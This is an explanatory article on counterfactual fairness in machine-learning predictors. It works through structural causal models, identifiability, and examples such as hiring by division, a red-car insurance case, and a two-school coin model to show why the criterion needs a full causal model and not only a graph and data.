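# Counterfactual fairness and its need for a full causal model, compared with total effect and no proxy discrimination

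## Causal models, latent variables and what data can settle

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for deciding whether a prediction about a person, such as a score that ranks job applicants, depends unfairly on a characteristic such as race or sex. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed it in 2017. Like total effect, effect of treatment on the treated and no proxy discrimination, it defines unfairness in terms of cause and effect. The four criteria use the same mathematical tools but differ in how much an analyst must know about the world before applying them.

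A counterfactual question can be an ordinary one, such as whether an employer who turned down a woman would have decided the same way had she been a man. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996; text from FindLaw), a United States appeals court said the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had remained the same".

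The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that must not unfairly influence the decision, and a and a' are two of its values. The features, X, are everything else on record about the person. Y is the outcome to be predicted, such as how well an applicant would do the job, and Ŷ is the prediction or decision whose fairness is in question.

With a stack of hiring records in hand, the obvious move is to compare the groups. Demographic parity holds when predictions have the same distribution in each:

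P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a'), for every y, a and a'.

Anyone with the records can check this, which is much of its appeal. But it does not answer the question about the applicant, partly because it concerns averages. The judges in Carson imagine an employer who keeps black workers if they rank in the top quarter of the staff and white workers if they rank in the top half. A black employee at the 60th percentile loses a job that a white colleague at the same rank keeps, and the employer cannot undo that by hiring another black worker later, even if the numbers then balance.

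An unequal average is also hard to interpret, because the same gap can arise whether an admissions office marks women down or never looks at sex. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts that each department nonetheless admitted men and women at roughly equal rates. The overall gap arose because a larger share of the women had applied to the most selective departments. This does not settle whether the university discriminated, since one might still ask why women applied where they did.

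### A hiring model in three equations

Separating such cases requires a description of the process that produced the data, usually a structural causal model. This model has four parts: the observed variables; latent variables, U, which are unobserved background causes; an equation for each observed variable, which computes it from other observed variables and some of the latent ones; and a probability distribution over the latent variables.

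The following small model adapts one that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) built around the Berkeley case in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. A firm has a technical division and a clerical division, and applicants choose which to apply to.

- A = 1 (man) if U_A < 0.5; otherwise A = 0 (woman).
- X = 1 (technical) if U_X < 0.5 + 0.2A; otherwise X = 0 (clerical).
- Ŷ = 1 (job offer) if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7X; otherwise Ŷ = 0 (no offer).

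The three latent variables are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. U_X represents an applicant's leaning towards one kind of work or the other, and U_Y represents the interview, where a low value means a good impression. These three variables are the only source of randomness in the model. Given their values, the equations determine everything else, so each setting of U corresponds to a particular applicant.

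Under these equations, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the technical division, which makes offers to 80% of its applicants, while the clerical division makes offers to 10%. Men therefore get offers at a rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%, and women at a rate of 45%. The gap is 14 percentage points, although A does not appear in the third equation. A second firm, whose third equation is instead "Ŷ = 1 if U_Y < 0.45 + 0.14A", has the same offer rates, but its offers depend on sex and on nothing else on the form. Plečko and Bareinboim use a pair of this kind to show that a gap between groups does not identify the mechanism that produced it. Breaking offers down by division would distinguish these two firms, so richer data can sometimes settle a causal question, but it is hard to know when.

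### What a causal graph keeps

Nobody outside the firm has the equations, so an analyst can reasonably claim to have only a causal graph. The graph has one node for each observed variable, and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may appear in the second's equation. For the hiring case, a cautious analyst would draw A → X, X → Ŷ and A → Ŷ.

The graph shows the possible inputs to each equation but omits the form of the equations and the distribution of U. Both firms fit this graph, since an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. A firm whose offers depend on the product of A and X, favouring men only in the technical division, fits it too. The graph's assumptions are its missing arrows. For example, an analyst who draws no arrow from Ŷ to X assumes that the firm's decision does not affect which division the applicant chose.

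In the graph, a descendant of A is any variable that A influences, directly or through other variables. A mediator is a descendant of A that also influences the prediction, as the choice of division does here. If applicants' hobbies depended on their sex but the firm ignored hobbies, hobbies would be a descendant of A but not a mediator. A confounder influences both A and the prediction. Suppose the region where an applicant's parents lived affects both the applicant's likely ethnic group and which office handles the application, and some offices hire more freely than others. Ethnic group and job offers will then be correlated in the records even if no office considers ethnicity.

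Plečko and Bareinboim discuss risk-scoring software used in Broward County, Florida, which was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people than white people as at high risk of reoffending. They treat juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the charge as mediators between race and the score, and age and sex as confounders. The 9-point gap could come partly from race directly, partly through the mediators and partly from the confounders.

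Hidden causes need a mark of their own. If two observed variables share a latent cause, or have latent causes that are correlated, the analyst joins them with a two-headed arrow. A model is Markovian when its latent variables are independent and no two observed variables share one. The hiring model is Markovian. It is semi-Markovian if pairs of observed variables share hidden causes, which is what happens to the regional example when the records omit the region. (Some authors use "semi-Markovian" more loosely, for any pattern of dependence among the latent variables.)

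### Seeing, intervening, imagining otherwise

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about such a system into three levels, often called the ladder of causation: association, intervention and counterfactuals. He argues that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. He also argues that statistics alone cannot even express some questions, such as whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination.

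The lowest level is seeing. P(y | a) is the probability of decision y among people recorded as being in group a. Demographic parity belongs to this level.

An intervention sets everybody's A to a from outside the system, and P(y | do(a)) is the probability of y under that intervention. To calculate it, one replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations and the distribution of U unchanged. Nobody can run that experiment on an applicant's sex, but the calculation requires only the model. In the hiring model, the results are the same 59% and 45% as before, because nothing influences both A and the offer.

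When there is confounding, an observed association can have the opposite direction to the causal effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a medical example in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to every patient, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one.

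The highest level is imagining what would have happened if something had been different. P(y_a' | evidence) is the probability that the decision would have been y had A been a', given evidence from the real world, where A may well have been a. The subscript marks the imagined change. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, read P(y_a' | y, a) as the probability that a white applicant who got the job would still have got it had he been non-white. The evidence can be everything recorded about one person or only their group membership, as in P(Y_x | X = x'), which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives for this level.

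Take a woman who applied to the clerical division and got no offer. Would she have got one as a man? With the full model, one can work it out:

1. Use the evidence to narrow down her latent variables. A woman who chose the clerical division must have U_X of at least 0.5, and a clerical applicant without an offer must have U_Y of at least 0.1.
2. Set A to 1 and keep her latent variables as they are.
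3. Run the remaining equations again. As a man she would have chosen the technical division if her U_X lay below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.2/0.5, or 40%. There she would have got an offer if her U_Y lay below 0.8, which has a probability of 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. Had she still chosen the clerical division, the same interview would have failed again.

The answer is 0.4 × 0.78, or about 31%, if her choice of division may change along with her sex, as counterfactual fairness allows. But the court's phrase is ambiguous. If "everything else" includes the division she applied to, the answer is zero, because this firm's decision rule does not use sex.

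### Identifiability

Steps 1 and 3 used the information that the graph leaves out, which matters only if that information could change the answer. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, make this question precise by considering all the models that share some description, such as a causal graph. A quantity is identifiable from given data if the data determine it uniquely in all of those models. Two models that share the graph and the data but give different answers are enough to prove that a quantity is not identifiable. More records would not help, because both models imply the same distribution from which the records are drawn.

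Failing to find such a pair does not prove that none exists. But Shpitser and Pearl also give an algorithm that takes a counterfactual and a graph and either expresses the counterfactual in terms of experimental results or fails. They prove that whenever it fails, such a pair exists.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of models for the second level, each using two fair coins. In the first model, one coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers. In the second model, patients get the treatment when the coins match. They recover if the first coin shows heads, and treatment would also cure anyone with tails on the first coin and heads on the second. These people never get the treatment, because their coins don't match, so the records never show this cure. Both models produce all four combinations of treatment and recovery equally often.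 But if everyone were treated, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

The problem in that example comes from unobserved variables that influence both treatment and recovery. It disappears in a Markovian model, where no unobserved variable influences more than one observed variable. *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2022) reports that every causal effect of the form P(y | do(a)) is identifiable from observational data in a Markovian model, but only some are in semi-Markovian models, which allow shared unobserved causes.

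Counterfactuals are harder to settle with data, as the hiring model shows. If the second equation is changed for men only, so that a man applies to the technical division when U_X is above 0.3 instead of below 0.7, the share of men who do so is still 70%. The graph is the same, the model is still Markovian, and every table of records and every experiment on A, on X or on both would give the same results. But the woman without an offer, whose U_X is at least 0.5, would now certainly have chosen the technical division had she been a man, and her chance of an offer in that case rises from 31% to 78%. It may seem odd that the leanings that take a woman into clerical work should take a man out of it, and an analyst may have good reason to reject the second model, but that reason can't come from the data. Loftus and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can test whether structural equations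 with latent variables are correct without making further untestable assumptions.

This example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, information from one level cannot answer every question at the next. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a treatment that always produces recovery when patients never recover without it. Experiments then determine the counterfactuals too, because no latent variable affects the response.

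Experiments can also answer somewhat more counterfactual questions than researchers once thought. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly, assuming that each person goes through each causal process at most once. One of their methods is to change the name or pronouns on a job application, which changes the sex the recruiter perceives but not the applicant's history. In the hiring model, this would test whether the firm responds to sex when the division is held fixed. It would not show which division the woman would have chosen as a man, because she can make that choice only once and has already made it as a woman.

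## What counterfactual fairness asks of a predictor

To turn a calculation like the one about the clerical applicant into a test, an analyst has to decide what counts as evidence about a person and what may change in the imagined world. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, do both in one equation. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a),

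for every x, a, a' and y.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same evidence, which is written to the right of the bar and consists of the person's actual group and everything else on record about them. To the left of the bar, Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) is the prediction the model produces when the analyst sets A to a' and leaves the latent variables U unchanged. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explains that he and his co-authors could have written Ŷ_a and Ŷ_a' instead, but kept the U because the first step in any actual calculation is to infer what they can about U from the record. A record usually narrows U down without fixing it, so the equation compares distributions rather than single predictions.

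The left-hand side sets A to the value it already has, which changes nothing. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) call this principle the consistency rule in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. So the left-hand side is the distribution of predictions that people with this record actually get, and the right-hand side is the distribution that the same people would have got in the other group.

The analyst uses X = x to learn about U and then recomputes every feature that A influences, so grades, income or choice of job may all differ in the imagined world. X = x is the easiest part of the definition to misread, because it does not hold the features at x in that world.

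In the hiring model of the previous section, any woman who applied to the clerical division has the record A = 0, X = 0 and a 10% chance of an offer. As a man, she would, as before, have had a 40% chance of choosing the technical division, where her chance of an offer would have been 80%. Otherwise it would still have been 10%, so her overall chance would have been 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%. Because the two chances differ, the firm's offers are not counterfactually fair, even though the firm never looks at sex. The earlier figure of 31% was for a woman whom the firm had already turned down, but the definition does not use the decision as evidence. One such record is enough to fail a predictor, because the equation has to hold for every record.

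This verdict will seem harsh to someone who regards the choice of division as the applicant's own business. The basic definition makes no exception for features that the analyst judges acceptable, but in a supplement Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent variant that keeps such features at their recorded values. The firm passes under that variant.

Counterfactual fairness also places no condition on accuracy. Silva remarks that a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair. To see how a perfect predictor can be unfair, suppose a bank wants to predict who will default on a loan, and people without jobs default. Qualified job applicants are hired unless the employer is prejudiced against their group. Kusner and colleagues point out that a predictor equal to the true outcome would then be unfair, because some of the people it marks as defaulters would have had jobs and repaid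 their loans if they had belonged to the other group.

*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation as the 2017 definition but restricts X to features that A does not influence, and holds those fixed. Its example is a student whose admission should not change if her gender were reversed while her grades and recommendation letters stayed the same. Under the 2017 definition, her grades would stay the same only if gender had no influence on them. Leaving descendants of A out of the evidence also makes the test weaker, because it then averages over people whose full records differ. If A influences every feature, only the group is left to condition on, and the test becomes the same kind of comparison as the effect of treatment on the treated.

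### The red car

Textbooks call the three steps of the hiring calculation abduction, action and prediction. Kusner and colleagues' main example is simple enough to work through by hand.

A car insurer wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressiveness, U, which nobody records, causes accidents and also a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. The graph is A → X ← U → Y, where X stands for the car. The supplement uses linear equations with unspecified coefficients. With numbers filled in, and with X as a score for how red the car is, they might be:

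- X = 2A + U
- Y = 3U

Consider a driver with A = 1 and X = 3.

1. Abduction: 3 = 2 × 1 + U, so U = 1.
2. Action: set A to 0 and keep U at 1.
3. Prediction: X = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1.

If this driver had belonged to the other group, the car would have been less red. The driver's aggressiveness would have been the same, and the accident rate would still have been 3.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out of its data to be fair, and fits a straight line that predicts accidents from X alone. Computer scientists call this policy fairness through unawareness. If half the drivers have A = 1 and U has a variance of 1, the least-squares slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 3/(4 × 0.25 + 1) = 1.5. The car then contributes 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to this driver's predicted accident rate, but would have contributed 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 if A had been 0. Race has added 3 points to the prediction, even though race has nothing to do with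 accidents. Other variances would change the slope but could not make it zero. X depends on both aggressiveness and race, so a prediction based only on X reflects both.

If the insurer also uses race, least squares gives the predictor 3X − 6A, because U = X − 2A and the accident rate is exactly 3U. The prediction for the driver is 9 − 6 = 3, and in the counterfactual world it is also 3 × 1 − 0 = 3. The predictor is counterfactually fair because the −6A term removes exactly the effect of race on X. Leaving race out makes the predictor unfair, even though race does not affect accident rates in this example.

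Including race in the regression works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it does not work in general. Kusner and colleagues also describe a university that predicts its students' success after graduation, where discrimination affects both the academic record and the later success. If the equation for X stays the same and Y = 3U + A, the regression on X and A gives 3X − 5A. This is 4 for a student with A = 1 and X = 3, and would have been 3 for the same student had A been 0. Because the regression predicts success accurately, it reproduces the effect of discrimination on success.

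The paper's policing example is similar. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests. With Y = 3U + X, the regression gives 4X − 6A, which is 6 in the actual world and 4 in the imagined one. In both examples, 3X − 6A would still be fair because it still equals 3U, but it would no longer be the best forecast of Y.

### Two people with the same features

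The fair predictor 3X − 6A gives different predictions to drivers who have equally red cars but different races. A driver with X = 3 and A = 1 gets a prediction of 3, and a driver with X = 3 and A = 0 gets 9. An auditor who compared these two drivers without knowing the equations might conclude that the insurer was blatantly pricing by race.

But the two drivers differ in more than race. The second has a U of 3, since nothing except aggressiveness would lead someone in that group to a car that red. Kusner and colleagues make the point with an even simpler equation, X = A + U, and a predictor Ŷ = λU, where λ is any number other than zero. Among people who share X = x, those with A = a have U = x − a, and those with A = a' have U = x − a'. The difference between their average predictions is therefore

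E[Ŷ | do(A = a), X = x] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a'), X = x] = λ(a' − a),

which is not zero. (The supplement prints the sign the other way round, which does not affect the argument.) For any one person, though, the prediction is λU in both worlds, and the difference is zero.

Comparing people with equal features can also hide an effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss a model in which workers gain skill from college and from professional experience, and their salary depends only on their skill. Suppose each source adds one point. At skill level 1, graduates and non-graduates earn the same, so college appears to have no effect on salary. But the non-graduates at that level have experience, and college would have raised them to level 2 and doubled their pay.

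Silva calls the difference between two interventions at a fixed X "non-sensical" when A influences X, because the same person would not in general have that X under both. At best, it compares two sets of people with the same X. This problem does not arise for features that A does not influence. For example, if changing an applicant's race would not change her age, comparing applicants of the same age does not mix different kinds of people.

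A predictor that treats people with the same features differently can even be the more appealing one. Silva imagines two applicants with the same exam score, one of whom has a disability that can lower scores but never raise them. She would have scored the same or higher without the disability, and the other applicant would have scored the same or lower with it. Each applicant therefore has a pair of scores, one with the disability and one without, and the pair stays the same whichever condition is actual. A predictor that uses only this pair is counterfactually fair. If its prediction rises with both scores, it ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other, whereas an admissions office that looked only at actual scores would treat them as equals.

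Under the equivalent definition in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021), a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it treats every actual record the same as its counterfactual counterpart. For the red-car driver with A = 1 and X = 3, the counterpart is a driver with A = 0 and X = 1. When each record has exactly one counterpart, as here, an analyst can run the test without knowing how U is distributed. But she still has to know which records to pair, and she can't learn that from the data alone.

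### Predictors that pass

The easiest way to build a counterfactually fair predictor is to use only variables that are not descendants of A. Kusner and colleagues prove in a lemma that if Ŷ is a function only of such variables, it is counterfactually fair. The latent variables qualify because nothing in the model influences them.

For the proof, let W be a variable that is not a descendant of A. A is not a direct or indirect input to the equation for W, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Replacing the equation for A therefore does not change any equation that determines W, so for any given setting of the latent variables, W has the same value whether A is a or a'. Both sides of the definition also condition on the same evidence, so they use the same distribution over those settings. W therefore has the same distribution on both sides, as does any function of one or more non-descendants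 of A.

The proof uses only the causal graph. An insurer can therefore use a recorded feature that is not a descendant of race without knowing any of the model's equations, although such features may be scarce for race and sex.

The lemma also allows a predictor to use causes of A. If race is the protected attribute and the mother's race is one of its causes, a predictor may use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who finds this absurd should add the mother's race to the protected attributes, and that the protected set would typically be expected to include its own causes. Some later researchers thought the definition required including these causes. Silva says that it never did, and takes the blame for a confusing paragraph. The analyst makes a value judgement about which attributes deserve protection before applying the definition.

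The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The predictor 3X − 6A uses both A and a descendant of A, yet it is counterfactually fair because the two influences cancel. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example that does not use A as an input. In its model, X is the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1, plus 2 if the person belongs to one of the groups. A predictor that depends only on whether X is odd or even is then fair, because changing the group changes X by 2, which leaves it odd or even as before. In the red car example, a premium that rises and falls with X in a repeating cycle of length exactly 2 would be fair for the same reason, so the supplement is slightly too strict when it rules out every non-constant predictor that uses X alone.

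Such cancellations are fragile. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, in almost all structural causal models the only functions of the features that stay the same when A changes are those that ignore A's descendants. If A influences every feature, only constant functions are left, which are useless as predictors. The red car example avoids this because its equation uses the same number U in both worlds, and anyone who knows A and X can calculate U exactly. Without such an equation, an analyst who wants more than a constant has to estimate latent variables, and needs a model that contains them.

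### A stricter version, and a rival

Equal distributions are a weaker demand than equal predictions. Kusner and colleagues consider the stronger one in their supplement:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) | X = x, A = a) = 1.

Under this version, each person must get the same prediction in both worlds, except in cases with probability zero, a condition called almost-sure equality. Two people with the same record may still get different predictions.

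Fawkes and Evans give a two-coin example that satisfies the 2017 definition but not the stricter one. A hiring version might have a firm with two interviewers, one who accepts only men and one who accepts only women, and an unrecorded coin toss that decides who sees each applicant. Every applicant would have got the opposite decision had their sex been different, so the firm fails the stricter definition for all of them. It satisfies the 2017 definition because a woman's chance of an offer is one half and would also have been one half had she been a man.

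Kusner and colleagues nonetheless prefer the weaker version. They find the stricter one less elegant, and it would also rule out a predictor that added random noise separately in each world, which they are not sure is unfair. They add that the two versions agree whenever Ŷ is a deterministic function of U and X. The versions do agree for the predictors their own algorithm builds, which use only latent variables and non-descendants of A. But they can disagree for other deterministic predictors, such as the interviewers, whose decisions are a deterministic function of the applicant's sex and the coin.

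The versions agree if the prediction is a fixed function of the record, as when software computes a score from a stored file. The left-hand side of the definition then puts all its probability on one value, so the right-hand side must do the same, and every setting of U that is compatible with the record must yield that value. Fawkes and Evans prove this for functions of the features, and *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) uses much the same reasoning for deterministic predictors.

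Silva goes further and calls the cases where the versions differ essentially useless. His example is a predictor that uses one source of noise when A is 0 and a separate but identically distributed source when A is 1, which nobody would have a reason to build. His view seems right for designing a predictor, because the designer chooses its inputs. It is less convincing for auditing human decisions, where an unrecorded influence may well interact with sex, as the coin does. Silva responds to such worries by saying that the definition was meant for building predictors, not for diagnosing existing decisions.

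The same gap underlies a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness is an individual-level criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim say it is not, because the definition does not require equal predictions for each setting of the latent variables. Silva insists that it is, because the definition compares people with themselves and not with others. Both descriptions are accurate, since the definition compares each person with themselves but then averages over everyone who shares that person's record. In the example of the interviewers' applicants, this averaging hides all the individual differences.

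The rival criterion comes from a hiring case in Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's textbook. Mary has the credentials for a job but does not get it, and she believes the reason is that she mentioned in the interview that she is gay. The textbook measures the strength of her case by the probability that the firm would have hired her had the interviewer believed she was straight, given that he believed she was gay and that the firm did not hire her. This is an instance of what the textbook calls the probability of sufficiency. Kusner and colleagues write it for a general predictor as

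P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) ≠ y | X = x, A = a, Ŷ = y),

and note that one could call a predictor fair if this probability stays below some chosen limit for every x, a and a'.

Unlike their own definition, this one also conditions on the prediction, Ŷ = y. In the hiring model, that lowers the chance that the woman would have got an offer as a man from 38% to 31%, because a rejection from the clerical division is a sign that the interview went badly.

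Kusner and colleagues reject this criterion for prediction because it assumes somebody has already made a decision. To work out what a predictor's output should be, its designer would have to use that same output as evidence about an applicant's latent variables. Reading Ŷ as the true outcome Y does not help, since nobody knows Y when the prediction is due. They accept the probability of sufficiency for assessing an existing process, and it is the more natural of the two quantities for Mary's lawyer, who has to explain a rejection.

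## Why data and a causal graph cannot settle it

An analyst can use the structural equations to recalculate a person's features for the other group. A causal graph and data alone are not enough to do this when the record contains a mediator, as an example with one feature and one coin shows.

### Two models and one coin

Suppose every pupil takes either physics (W = 1) or languages (W = 0), and a firm later offers jobs to exactly those applicants who took physics, so Ŷ = W. A is sex, with A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men. There are two kinds of school, U = 0 and U = 1. A fair coin decides which kind a pupil attends, whatever the pupil's sex, and the firm's records omit the school. The schools might work in either of two ways:

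- Model 1: W = U. One kind of school teaches physics to everybody, and the other teaches languages to everybody.
- Model 2: W = U if A = 0, and W = 1 − U if A = 1. One kind of school steers girls into physics and boys into languages, and the other kind does the reverse.

Both models fit the graph A → W → Ŷ. In both, half the women and half the men took physics, and the firm hires half of each group. Experiments would not distinguish the models either. In either model, half the pupils would take physics if someone could set every pupil's sex, and the firm would hire whoever took physics if someone assigned the subjects.

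In both models, a woman who took physics and got the job must have gone to a school with U = 1. In model 1, she would still have taken physics and got the job had she been a man. Every other applicant's decision would also stay the same if their sex were changed, so no decision depends on sex. In model 2, she would have taken languages and got no offer had she been a man, and every other applicant's decision would also flip. The probability P(Ŷ_{A←1}(U) = 1 | W = 1, A = 0) is therefore 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2.

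Model 2 resembles the firm whose two interviewers each accept only one sex. That firm satisfies the 2017 definition because nothing in its record reveals how the coin fell. In model 2, the record contains W, and anyone who knows W and the applicant's sex can work out how the coin fell. Model 2 therefore violates the definition, but only an analyst who knows that model 2 is the true one can establish this.

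Recording the school would settle the question. Loftus and colleagues claim that structural equations are untestable, except for those that depend only on observed variables. But real records are always incomplete, and U stands for whatever they omit.

The two models are the ends of a continuum, which Fawkes and Evans describe using response functions. When A and W are binary, any setting of the latent variables makes W respond to A in one of four ways: W is always 0, always 1, equal to A, or the opposite of A. However complicated the latent variables are, they matter for W only through the share of the population that responds in each way. Let λ be the share who would take physics as either sex. Because half of each sex takes physics, the share who would take languages as either sex must also be λ, and the other two shares must each be 1/2 − λ. Every λ from 0 to 1/2 fits the data. A woman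 who took physics would, as a man, have had a λ/(1/2) = 2λ chance of an offer, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The firm is counterfactually fair only if λ = 1/2, which is model 1.

The data supply three equations (two rates, and the fact that the shares add up to one) for four unknown shares. The shortfall grows quickly with the number of causes. By the counting rule in *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a binary feature with two binary causes has 16 possible response functions, but the data supply only five equations.

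If 70% of men and 50% of women had taken physics, the firm would have been unfair whatever the shares, because some people's subject would have to depend on their sex. In this graph, then, an analyst can sometimes prove from the data that a predictor is unfair, but cannot prove that it is fair. Fawkes and Evans show that this asymmetry is general, in that no pattern of statistical independence limits how many yes-or-no decisions would flip.

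If sex and subject are independent in the data, that justifies deleting the arrow between them only if the analyst assumes faithfulness, which means that an independence in the data comes from a missing arrow and not from influences that happen to cancel. Without the arrow, W would not be a descendant of A, and the firm would be fair by Kusner and colleagues' lemma. Programs that infer causal graphs from data often assume faithfulness, and the usual defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero in a model drawn at random. But Fawkes and Evans show that, among discrete models that already have the required independences, those in which nobody's decision would change also have probability zero. Both results are correct. Which one should guide the analyst depends on whether she had reason to think, before seeing the data, that sex might have no influence at all on the choice of subject,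 and that reason has to come from knowledge of schools.

### One feature in two worlds

W₀ is the subject a person would take if they were a woman, and W₁ is the subject the same person would take if they were a man. Each model assigns every person a pair (W₀, W₁).

| As a woman | As a man | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | physics | 1/2 | 0 |
| physics | languages | 0 | 1/2 |
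| languages | physics | 0 | 1/2 |
| languages | languages | 1/2 | 0 |

An experiment on A can measure how often W₀ is physics and how often W₁ is, but both frequencies are one half in both models. The models differ only in the joint distribution of W₀ and W₁, which an experimenter could observe only by bringing up the same child twice. Shpitser and Pearl give a medical example, the share of deaths among treated patients that would not have happened without the treatment. No experiment can find this share, because nobody can both give a patient the treatment and withhold it. The share is still well defined. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* distinguishes whether a counterfactual is well defined from whether it can be measured, since a model can fix the value of a counterfactual that no available experiment could measure.

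Counterfactual fairness needs this joint distribution whenever W is part of the evidence. In a Markovian model where A influences the prediction through W, and perhaps directly as well,

P(Ŷ_{a'} = y | W = w, A = a) = Σ_{w'} P(Ŷ = y | W = w', A = a') × P(W_{a'} = w' | W = w, A = a).

The sum runs over the values w' that the feature might have had in the other group. The first factor is how often people in that group with feature w' get decision y, which an analyst can look up in the records. The second factor is the probability that W would have been w', given that it was in fact w. This probability relates W's value in the actual world to its value in the counterfactual one.

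The second factor makes a large difference for the clerical applicant in the hiring model. If she had been a man, her chance of an offer would have been 38% under the original equations. Under the reversed equation for men, which fits the data equally well, she would certainly have chosen the technical division, and her chance would have been 80%. Other Markovian models that fit the data give values in between. All of these values are above her actual chance of 10%, so the firm is unfair whichever model is true. Methods that compute such ranges, like the one in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), can therefore sometimes determine whether a firm is fair without an exact number.

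Shpitser and Pearl call the underlying pattern the w-graph. To draw it, put the actual world and the imagined world side by side. In the actual world A points to W, and in the imagined world the fixed value a' points to W_{a'}. The latent cause U points to both, because both worlds contain the same person:

A → W ← U → W_{a'} ← a'

The arrows form a letter w when the three causes are drawn above the two effects. Shpitser and Pearl state that whenever A directly influences W, the joint probability of W and W_{a'} is not identifiable, even from the graph and the results of every possible experiment. Analysts usually factor a joint probability by conditioning on a variable that makes its parts independent, but here only U would do that, and U is unobserved.

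Hidden causes shared by several variables are a separate problem from conditioning on observations. Wu and colleagues illustrate the first with a "bow graph" and the second with the w-graph. The coin model is Markovian, so it has no hidden shared causes and its only problem is the conditioning. Wu and colleagues also classify causal fairness criteria by the evidence each one uses and the causal paths it follows. Total effect and counterfactual fairness both follow every path from A to the prediction. They differ only in that total effect uses no evidence, while counterfactual fairness uses the person's group and all their features.

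### When the graph is enough

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, give a condition that an analyst can check on the graph. They assume a Markovian model and let the evidence x be any selection of features. Then P(Ŷ_{a'} = y | x, a) is identifiable only if x contains no mediator between A and the prediction.

If the evidence leaves out the mediator W, the second factor in the formula above becomes P(W_{a'} = w' | A = a). In the coin graph, W's latent cause is unrelated to A, so if the people in group a had been in group a', their distribution of W would have been the one group a' actually has. The factor therefore equals P(W = w' | A = a'), and everything in the sum can be calculated from the records. Li and colleagues' version of the definition for recommender systems meets the condition because its evidence includes no descendants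 of A.

But the coin firm passes this weaker test under both models. A woman's chance of an offer is one half, and it would still be one half if she were a man, even in model 2, where changing her sex would flip every decision. The analyst can compute the test's result only because the test does not distinguish the two models.

Wu, Zhang and Wu state their condition as "if and only if", which is correct when the evidence is the full record, as in the 2017 definition, but can fail when the evidence includes only part of it. Suppose everyone who takes physics receives a certificate, which the firm ignores, and the evidence includes the certificate but not the subject. The certificate is not a mediator, but W can be inferred from it, so the two coin models differ exactly as before. The paper derives its result in an example graph that has no arrow from a mediator to a feature the predictor ignores,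 and one step in deriving the bounds depends on there being no such arrow.

Outside Markovian models, a feature can cause the same problem without being an effect of the mediator. Shpitser and Pearl construct two models in which a pair of variables share a hidden cause. In the school example, the second variable might be membership of a chess club. In one model, the school alone determines both subject and club membership. In the other, both depend on the school and on sex, and the effect of the school is reversed between men and women. Both models predict the same results for every experiment. But a woman's club membership reveals what kind of school she attended, and given that information the models imply different answers about what she would have studied as a man. To be safe, an analyst would have to leave out anything that carries information about a mediator's latent causes.

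When the evidence is the full record, a graph and data can settle counterfactual fairness only where the question reduces to whether the predictor uses A. If the record contains no mediators, A can affect the prediction only directly, because nothing else the predictor uses would have been different in the other group. The right-hand side of the definition is then P(Ŷ = y | X = x, A = a'), so software can be tested by changing the entry for sex, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the score changes. The lemma guarantees counterfactual fairness if A is not an input, and a program that does take A as an input is counterfactually fair only if it gives the same output for either value.

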